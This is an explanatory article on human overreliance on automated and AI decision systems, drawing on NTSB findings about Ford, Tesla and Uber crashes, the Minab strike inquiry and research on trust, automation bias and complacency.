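# Overreliance on AI decision-making and the deaths attributed to it

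## The systems involved and the people who supervise them

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded in March that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free driving system had contributed to two fatal crashes. Later that year, officials described to Bloomberg an unpublished Pentagon inquiry into the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said some military staff had relied too heavily on artificial intelligence.

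Overreliance means depending on an automated system for more than it can deliver. Researchers studied it among pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed, and it can now arise wherever software steers, scores, recommends or answers. The consequences are usually minor, such as a missed motorway exit or a wasted afternoon. When somebody dies, investigators and courts have to work out what the system did, what the person supervising it was supposed to do, and how much the interaction between them contributed to the death.

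### Three positions a person can hold

A machine is least involved in a decision when it only gives advice. A decision-support system recommends, ranks or scores, and a person formally decides, as a driver does when she picks one of several routes proposed by a navigation app. The Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, nominally belongs in this category. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes it as a decision-support program. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, gave the same account in remarks reported in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. He said that software gets through the data quickly and humans make the final decision about what to attack and when. The safeguard is the person's chance to say no, but it offers little protection if she has no information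 beyond what the system has, or no time to find any.

A person who supervises a system watches it act and stands ready to take over. Drivers do this when they let a car hold its lane and speed on a motorway, which has become ordinary. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that, by Ford's own count, drivers covered a billion miles in five years with their hands off the wheel. The driver does not approve each movement of the steering. The car carries on unless she intervenes, so if she stops paying attention, the effect is the same as if she had agreed to what it does.

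The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and BlueCruise is at level 2, or partial driving automation. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a level 2 car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road, detects hazards and notices when the automation fails. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) explains that the human is still driving at this level, even with feet off the pedals. The human's role is less clear at level 3, where the car drives itself until it prompts the driver to take over. Only cars at levels 4 and 5 never need a person to step in.

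A person can also leave a question entirely to a system. Someone who asks a chatbot whether yesterday's chicken is safe to eat, then eats it or throws it out based only on the reply, is neither weighing advice nor supervising the system. This is not always a mistake, since hardly anyone checks a calculator's long division or needs to. It is a mistake when the system cannot answer the question reliably and the person had reason to know that.

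People supervising an automated system do not always realise that this is their role. Tesla sold a "Full Self-Driving Capability" whose name suggested that the car would take over, but Kahn and colleagues still classed it in 2024 as driver assistance, which the driver must supervise. Ford found the same confusion before BlueCruise went on sale. Confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019, described in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, record that some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings. Ford told the newspaper that it had since refined the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research had shown confusion after the launch.

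A person can also hold different positions for different parts of the same job. Hindustan Times reports that, according to the officials' account of the Pentagon inquiry, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they were taking Maven's advice on what to strike but had left it to the system, perhaps without noticing, to check whether the intelligence was current.

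### Kinds of system

How much a person can know about a system's likely failures depends a good deal on how the system works. Four kinds of system recur in the fatal cases.

The simplest systems follow fixed rules, which a designer writes in advance and the machine applies the same way every time. Ford's adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that keeps a chosen speed and a distance from the car in front, has one such rule. Above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a detected vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Anyone who knows this rule can predict this behavior, but according to the NTSB, the owner's manual did not mention it, although it did warn that cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system.

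Statistical risk scores are built from records of past cases. An analyst works out which recorded facts were associated with a bad outcome, and how strongly, and turns those weights into a formula. The formula converts the facts of a new case into a number or a grade. Lenders' credit scores are a familiar example. These scores rank people by the estimated likelihood of the outcome, using only facts that were recorded.

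Learned classifiers sort things into categories, such as pedestrian or lamp post, using criteria that no one wrote. Developers supply many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its labels mostly match those in the examples. The classifier can be very accurate on inputs that resemble the examples, but its failures are harder to predict than those of a written rule because developers can't read the criteria it uses.

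Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to give helpful replies. Unlike a classifier, which can only return one of its categories, a language model will answer almost any question in fluent prose, even when it has no sound information on the subject, and the reply may read the same either way.

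Real products combine these kinds of systems. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes Maven as a single interface that merges satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. According to the article, Anthropic's language model Claude works within Maven, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for striking them. Blaming or clearing "the AI" in such a case leaves out which component someone relied on and for what.

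Some of the best-documented harm involves systems that would not normally be called AI. In Britain, a faulty accounting system led the Post Office to prosecute 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement they had not committed. Kahn and colleagues treat the affair as a case of misplaced faith in a machine. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial contrary evidence, even though that meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Their study also draws on airliners and on the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems for the same reason. When someone must decide whether to act on a wrong output, it matters less whether the output came from a neural network or ordinary bookkeeping code than whether that person has reason to doubt it and the means to check it.

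Older cases are also useful because investigators have often had years to complete their work on them. It is less certain how far their lessons apply to chatbots. Unlike an accounting program that shows a false balance, a chatbot can defend a false answer at length, politely and with reasons. Evidence from autopilots and missile batteries does not cover this behavior.

### False alarms, missed cases and base rates

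A system that looks for danger can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, which the NTSB defines as an alert or a safety system activating when no hazard exists. It can also give no warning when a hazard does exist, which is a missed case. How far people can trust a warning, or the absence of one, depends on how often the system makes each error and on the base rate, which is how common the danger is in the whole group.

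Suppose a system screens 1,000 cases, of which 10 are dangerous. It flags nine of the dangerous cases and one in ten of the harmless ones.

| | System raises a flag | System stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 (missed case) | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 (false alarms) | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The system is right 900 times out of 1,000, and its maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. Yet only 9 of the 108 flags point to real danger, about one in twelve. (A device that never raised a flag at all would be right 99% of the time.) In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangerous cases that the system catches and *f* the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

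*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here, the share of flags that are correct is 0.009 / 0.108, or 8.3%. If the base rate rises to 10% and the system stays the same, 1,000 cases will produce 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flag is right half the time. Someone who has learned how often flags are right in one setting therefore cannot assume the same rate in another where the danger is rarer or more common.

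The table also suggests how experience misleads. Someone who works with this system for long enough learns that most flags are false alarms, and may start to dismiss them. They also learn that when the system raises no flag, nothing is wrong 891 times in 892. Both lessons are statistically correct, but both fail in the rare case the system exists to catch. Supervising a car is an extreme version of this because trouble is so infrequent. Ford's customers had driven hundreds of millions of miles, and the company had reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its automated driving technology may have been engaged, three of them fatal, according to The Wall Street Journal's reading of federal data. The NTSB thinks such reports are probably incomplete, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable crash rate. Even if they severely undercount crashes, the ordinary driver would still have years of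 uneventful trips.

Requiring more certainty before a system reacts reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Ford made this trade-off with its 65 mph rule. At long range and high speed, sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking hard in response endangers the traffic behind. Ford therefore chose to have its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at those speeds. Both cars in the two fatal crashes were travelling above 70 mph. Even below 65 mph, the system slows only if its sensors identify an object with enough confidence. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, also needs high confidence from radar and camera together before it acts.

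Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. The figure doesn't show how many of the errors were harmless objects labeled as military and how many were military objects the software missed, a difference that matters a great deal to people on the ground.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that overreliance on AI killed someone vary greatly in how far an outsider can check them, and it helps to sort them into four grades on that basis. The grades don't measure truth, because a leak may be accurate and an official body may have reasons to go easy on itself. Such leniency is more of a worry when a military investigates its own strike than when the NTSB investigates a carmaker.

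Published official findings rank highest. The NTSB's report on the Ford crashes includes overreliance in the probable cause of both, and gives the recorded speeds, the record of the driver's gaze in one crash and the absence of any braking, so readers can follow its reasoning. It also lists the other causes, including distraction in both crashes and alcohol in one. Because the finding is public, Ford could respond to it. Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the company told CNN the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's conclusion, because a system can work as its maker intended and still allow a driver to depend on it too much.

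Official evidence can also point away from overreliance. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a grandmother. The following month, McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026) reported that, according to the agency, the driver had overridden the self-driving mode. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the findings. Preliminary findings can change, but on this evidence the case does not belong among deaths from overreliance.

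Officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry are weaker evidence, because although the inquiry had official authority, the public learns its conclusions through people who choose what to pass on. The claim about Minab rests on such accounts. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July 2026, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether "relied too heavily" is the investigators' judgement or the officials' interpretation of it. Nor can they check the claim by Palantir, which makes Maven, that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

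Journalism that rests on unnamed sources, with no identifiable inquiry behind them, is weaker still, because there is no forthcoming document to check it against. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March 2026, cited sources whom Military Times describes as former military officials. They blamed outdated data that people had curated and fed into Maven. The officials who later spoke about the inquiry also cited old data, along with the way staff had used the software. The two accounts conflict less than the headline implies, since relying too much on a machine is also a human error. Still, a reader who had treated the March account as settled would have ruled out AI as a factor months too early.

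An allegation in a lawsuit is the least tested of the four. A complaint is one side's version, written to serve its case before a court has weighed any evidence, and many suits settle without establishing any facts. Even a sincere statement to a court may prove very little. After a Ford pickup hit a guardrail and overturned near Toledo, Ohio, the driver said in a court filing that it "went out of control", and his wife, a Ford engineer, told the company that BlueCruise had been on. Both survived. The Wall Street Journal reports their statements, which don't establish whether the system malfunctioned, the driver misread what it was doing, or something else caused the crash. Lawsuits do sometimes make internal documents and recorded data public, and those can deserve far more credit than the complaint.

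## When reliance becomes overreliance

An inquiry can find that someone relied too heavily on a system only if it has some standard for how much reliance was appropriate. The finding depends on how strict that standard is, because it could be set to count almost every accident involving a machine as overreliance or to excuse nearly everyone.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation or using it too little. Abuse means that designers automate a function and managers introduce it without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it.

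*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

The four categories affect one another. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, because it leaves the operator with whatever tasks the designers didn't automate. Calling something misuse therefore doesn't settle who is to blame.

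In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) treat misuse as overreliance and disuse as underreliance. They define overreliance on language models as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, either by accepting incorrect outputs or by inappropriately delegating decisions to it. Overreliance is usually unintentional, as when a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole that she had the expertise to notice.

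Overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, can be distinguished from overdependence, a long-term pattern of letting a system replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. Someone may have a chatbot draft every letter for years and never let a serious error through, while a doctor can follow a program's wrong diagnosis the first time she uses it. Each can also make the other more likely. Long dependence, for example, can erode the skills a person needs to catch the next error.

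### Trust and reliance

Reliance is observable behavior in which people act on a system's output or leave a task to it. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their model, people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and trust shapes their intention to rely on it. Whether they act on that intention depends on circumstances. For example, an operator may trust the automation but not have time to switch it on.

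People also rely on things they don't trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts her bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many of them did not think risk-assessment tools were especially reliable at predicting behavior, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. If such a judge follows a bad score, she has overrelied on the tool even though she never thought it especially reliable.

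Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. These attitudes help to explain overreliance and underreliance but are poor evidence of either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that participants' ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they relied on a system appropriately. So a record of where a driver was looking is better evidence of overreliance than her statement that she trusted the car.

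### The four outcomes in experiments

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have done without the system. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to decide, show them the system's advice, and then let them decide again. When the first decision and the advice differ, and one of them is correct, four outcomes are possible.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
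|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |

Two ratios summarise a series of such decisions. The first is how often the participant switched to the advice when her own answer was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often she kept her answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both, while someone who followed every piece of advice would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

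von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used these ratios in an experiment in which 46 people judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the diagnostic tool had learned from data with too many dengue cases. Participants found it harder to match their reliance to that tool's performance than to the performance of a tool trained on balanced data.

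The table leaves out every case in which the person and the system agreed from the start. If a doctor and the software both judge a scan to be clear and she sends the patient home, her behavior is the same whether she relied on the software or on herself. When both are wrong, the software may have contributed nothing to the error. Schemmer and colleagues consider this an ethical matter as well as a technical one, because it matters whether a system led someone to abandon a correct answer or merely failed to correct a wrong one. The same distinction matters when someone has to determine what caused a death.

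Including these cases can change the results a great deal. Suppose a system gives a participant 100 wrong answers. In 60 cases she had already made the same mistake and sticks to it. In the other 40 she was right at first, and she switches to the wrong answer in 10 of them. A researcher who counts every wrong answer she shares with the system will report 70% overreliance, while one who counts only the 40 cases where the advice could have misled her will report 25%. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the broader definition and ten used the narrower one, so a reader can't compare the rates without knowing which definition each study used.

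Outside the laboratory, people seldom record a first decision. A driver supervising a car never makes one, because the car is already steering. Chatbot conversations are also hard to fit into the table because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the chatbot's influence builds up over many exchanges and affects both how the user frames the question and which answer she accepts.

### Two standards for the same mistake

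Outside experiments, overreliance can be judged by whether it was reasonable for a person to accept an AI's output, given what she could have known at the time. An experimenter knows the correct answers and can score participants against them. Applying that standard to ordinary life would mean that a person overrelies whenever she accepts a wrong output, even if accepting it was reasonable.

A person who always follows a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 will eventually follow a wrong answer. Judged by the outcomes, she relied on the system appropriately 999 times and overrelied once, although she did the same thing each time. Being a little more sceptical would probably not have helped. If she had overruled the system in 20 cases without knowing which answers were wrong, she would have expected to catch 0.02 errors and spoil almost 20 correct answers.

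Whether she could have done better depends on the kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could identify, from systematic errors, which have one. If all the errors are random, they argue, a person concerned only with performance should always follow a system that performs better than she does on average. But if the system fails mainly on handwritten forms, for example, and this form was handwritten, she had a reason to look again. By the reasonableness standard, she overrelied only in the second case, and only if she could have found out about the weakness.

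Both standards appear in the work of Ibrahim and colleagues. They report that researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting a wrong output or delegating when delegation is undesirable. But when they had three language models sort 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents, they defined it as reliance without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. For open-ended uses of chatbots, they propose a more outcome-based definition, under which someone overrelies on the model if she relies on it and does not achieve the result she wanted. That may be practical for comparing large groups of users, but in an individual case it would count following sound advice as overreliance if bad luck prevented the desired result.

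The outcome standard also misses some cases of overreliance. A driver who reads messages for ten miles while the car steers, and arrives safely, has accepted no wrong output, but she relied on the car for a task it could not be trusted to do alone.

Overreliance is best defined as relying on a system more than is justified by its abilities and by what the person could know about them. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a system's output when following it would have been justified. Because the definition of overreliance refers to what a person could know, someone who didn't read the manual can still be overreliant. People are not overreliant for failing to account for information the maker withheld, such as Ford's 65 mph rule, but a general warning like the one in Ford's manual still counts against a driver who ignored it.

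### When a check is worth its cost

What counts as reasonable depends on the stakes, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With a check, the person pays *c* and still faces the errors that the check misses, which cost *p*(1 − *q*)*L* on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

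*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors, and an undetected error costs $10,000. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 uses, a check prevents $8 in losses on average, so a person should check. If it is wrong once in 2,000 uses, a check prevents only $4 in losses, so she should not. The break-even point is one error in 1,600 uses. For the user of the system that is right 999 times in 1,000, skipping this check was reasonable if an error would have cost less than $6,250. If an error would have cost more, skipping it was overreliance, even on the 999 occasions when the system was right.

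People seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which participants overrelied less when a correct answer was worth much more to them, as with emailing their boss rather than judging the mood of a tweet.

When *L* is a life, valued at a round $10 million, the same $5 check is worth making if the system fails more than once in 1.6 million uses. Almost any check that works and costs little is then worth making. If a reviewer sees only the system's own output, however, *q* is close to zero and her check achieves almost nothing, however grave the decision. Under the rule, that check is not worth making, but this does not justify following the system. The remaining options are to find a better check, decide by other means or accept the full risk. The cost *c* can also include lives, as it does for an air-defence crew who may be hit while they verify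 a target.

The rule is hard to apply because the user seldom knows *p*. She may estimate it from experience, but experience is a weak guide to rare failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, and one that fails once in 2,000 has a 61% chance. She therefore can't tell from a perfect record over 1,000 uses which of the two she has. The problem is worse where a life is at stake. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses fails 160 times as often as the break-even rate, yet nine times out of ten it will get through 1,000 uses without a failure. Someone who says the system had never failed her may be telling the truth and still have had too little evidence to stop checking.

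### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are borderline cases of overreliance. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Kahn and colleagues trace both accidents to complications from new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added to keep the aircraft stable and out of conditions that could lead to a stall.

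The crews fought MCAS as it pushed the nose down. Pilots could override it, but Kahn and colleagues say that Boeing had not communicated the change well to them. By the definition above, it is hard to say the crews relied too much on the software, since they resisted it and had not been given a fair chance to learn what it could do.

Boeing is a better candidate for overreliance. The NTSB reviewed the two fatal flights and a third on which the crew narrowly avoided a crash. It found that the pilots' responses varied between flights and did not match the assumptions Boeing had made when it classified the hazard of MCAS activating unintentionally. Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction in a particular way, which is closer to relying too much on pilots than on software. One could also say that Boeing relied too much on MCAS, because it left a safety task to software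 whose failures it had not properly provided for.

Parasuraman and Riley's "abuse" fits these facts better, because Boeing automated a function without due regard for what the crew would face when it went wrong. Kahn and colleagues add that this may have broken one of Boeing's own principles, to design for crews based on their past training and experience. They discuss the crashes in a study of automation bias, as an example of how design shapes the way people and systems interact. The crashes belong in such a study, but that doesn't make the 346 deaths a result of users depending too much on automation, and counting them that way would wrongly blame the users.

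### Is overreliance only hindsight?

A sceptic might say that overreliance is just a name for ordinary reliance that has gone wrong. Plenty of drivers look away while the car steers and are never investigated, but when one of them hits a stationary vehicle, the same behaviour is called overreliance. If the crash is the only difference, calling the behaviour overreliance does not explain why the crash happened.

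This is a good objection to the outcome standard. It is a weaker objection to the other standard, because the chance of error, the value of a check, the stakes and the information available are all fixed before the outcome is known. Under that standard, overreliance can be found even where no harm followed, and it can be predicted. Ford had noted the risk in internal documents years before the two fatal crashes.

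The objection is partly right, because investigators have to estimate what a person could have known, and a warning sign looks much more obvious to someone who knows what happened next. Investigators can guard against this by asking whether they would also say that everyone who behaved the same way and survived had relied too much on the system.

Jovchevski and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by tying the fault to evidence. They are concerned with automation bias, which is narrower than overreliance. On their account, a person shows automation bias only if there was evidence against the system's output and she had real access to it. This means that someone with the expertise her role requires could have recognised the conflict without unreasonable effort, not just that the information was on a screen. An operator with an impossible workload lacks this access, so she does not show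 automation bias if she misses the conflict.

They then distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, the person never consults the contrary evidence, which can amount to negligence in a high-stakes job. In the strong form, she has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway, treating its judgement as more authoritative than her own.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the strong form can be a bias even when a person lacks confidence in her own judgement and has seen the system do well, though deferring could be quite rational in those circumstances. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he isn't confident. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with this kind of income, but he defers because it has usually been accurate. If the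 decision proves wrong, they argue, it was biased because he had good reason not to trust the system in this case.

The example succeeds, but it doesn't need the condition "if the decision proves wrong". The officer is at fault because of what he knew about the data, and he knew it whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Their account reintroduces hindsight with this condition, and would be stronger without it.

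They accept that deference may be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable amount of time. Their moral complaint concerns high-stakes decisions in which a human is there specifically to exercise judgement. They think this person owes those affected a justification based on the facts of the case, and they consider "the system is usually right" insufficient by itself because it is a fact about the system.

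A defender of deference can reply that the system's record may be the best evidence anyone has. The checking rule shows why both sides have a point. A $5 check was not worth making for the system that errs once in 2,000 uses. But suppose the user notices something that is 100 times as common when the system is wrong as when it is right. The chance of an error rises to about 4.8%. She still has good reason to believe the system is probably right, but a check now saves $381 on average.

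Jovchevski and colleagues describe a radiologist whose software calls a lung nodule benign, although the nodule has irregular edges and the patient has smoked heavily. She thinks it is probably not benign, but defers to the software and discharges the patient without follow-up. Even if the software's record made its answer more likely to be right than hers, that would not justify the discharge, because she could have ordered another scan.

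## Complacency and deaths in partly automated cars

A driver who relies on automation may stop watching the road and so never suspect a problem, unlike a radiologist who looks at a scan but defers to her software despite her own suspicion. Researchers call this complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than its possible failures require, usually because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, quote a manual that NASA staff used to sort aviation incident reports, which equated complacency with "self-satisfaction". But their experiments suggest that people can become complacent in about 20 minutes even when they are trying to do a good job.

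### From good performance to inattention

Complacency starts because failures are rare, and people are poor at spotting rare things even when they are looking for them. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, viewers could identify hazards with 80% accuracy after a quarter to just under half a second of footage. When only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards that were sudden and obvious.

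Watching the road is also unrewarding when problems are rare. A driver learns nothing new from looking at an empty motorway, but she usually does from checking her phone or the map. She also learns which stretches the car can manage, such as a straight road with little traffic, and may relax there. Her attention can drift without her deciding to neglect the road. In studies on real roads, drivers using partial automation handled devices more and looked away for longer than those driving manually.

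Drivers may react more slowly to a hazard after a long glance away from the road. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, summarised by the NTSB, a hazard appeared only after drivers looked up from a task inside the car, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds and crashed more often. At 70 mph, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra half second. The drivers in the study were steering for themselves. A driver whose car is steering may need longer, because she also has to get her hands back on the wheel.

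### An experiment on constant reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how a system's track record affects the people monitoring it. In two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. The team's 1992 report details the design for 24 people. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a program watched four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. The experimenters warned everyone that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

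Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. In one group, the program consistently caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of the people and nine (56.25%) for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, averaging 72%.

The two groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. In every later ten-minute block, the varying-reliability group did significantly better, and after the fourth block it caught more than 80% of the faults that the program missed. Over the whole experiment, detection averaged about 82% with varying reliability and 33% with constant reliability. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, leaving participants to catch every fault themselves, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

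Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. When a device behaves the same way each time, people form a fixed view of it early and stop revising that view. They don't settle on a view if the device's behavior keeps changing.

Among people whose program performed steadily, those whose program missed seven of 16 faults monitored it measurably no better than those whose program missed two. This complicates the usual explanation that good performance makes people inattentive. Steady performance seems to have harmed monitoring more than good performance did, although an experiment with 24 people divided into four groups could easily overlook a moderate difference.

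The 1993 paper also found that people monitored the program very well, whatever its reliability, when monitoring was their only job. They became complacent only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. This suggests that drivers whose cars do the steering would watch the road well if they did nothing else, but in practice they do other things, some of them on the car's own screen. Drivers also wait far longer for a failure than the participants did, since even the more reliable program missed a fault every five minutes.

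### The hardest task and the least practice

Ten years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had traced the problem to the way engineers divide up work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators. They also ask operators to monitor the machine, although nobody can effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. By then they are out of practice, because manual skills fade without use, and they may not know how the situation developed.

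A study of colonoscopy tests the claim about practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark suspected polyps on live video. They compared only examinations that doctors performed without the software, before and after it became routine. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, about one in 17 of the later patients had adenomas that doctors missed but would previously have found.

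The result is consistent with Bainbridge's argument but does not prove it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Even if the software caused it, the doctors may have grown used to prompts and searched less carefully without them, rather than lost skill. That would be closer to complacency and probably easier to reverse.

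Lost skill explains little about the road crashes, because the drivers still knew how to brake, but it mattered more in an earlier plane crash. In July 2013 the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, let the aircraft get too low and slow on a visual approach to San Francisco. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died. The pilot flying had unintentionally turned off automatic airspeed control, and the crew did not monitor the speed adequately. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand". The agency recommended that the airline have its pilots do more manual flying.

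### A paid monitor in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a system meant to do all the driving, unlike the partial automation sold to the public, and it employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch, and intervene.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". It could not predict her path because Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had not designed its braking to avoid an imminent collision (KPBS, 2019), so avoiding her depended on the operator.

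Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each test car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise still used two. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber's supervisors rarely checked the footage, so nobody corrected her.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. It also cites the pedestrian's impairment and crossing point, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber.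 The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is right, better engineering could have prevented the death, as could an attentive operator. Telling the operator to pay attention would still have left Uber relying on one person to stay alert for hours, which research had shown people do badly.

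### Three Teslas and a sensor in the steering wheel

The versions of Tesla's Autopilot involved in three fatal crashes monitored whether drivers were engaged by measuring how much turning force their hands applied to the steering wheel. This is a weak test because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a message, or watch the road carefully with their hands in their lap.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove under a lorry that was crossing the highway. Tesla had not designed either Autopilot or the car's emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic of this kind. The driver neither braked nor steered away, and investigators could not establish what he had been doing. According to the NTSB, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time, but still let him continue.

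The NTSB's 2017 report attributes the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design contributed to this overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

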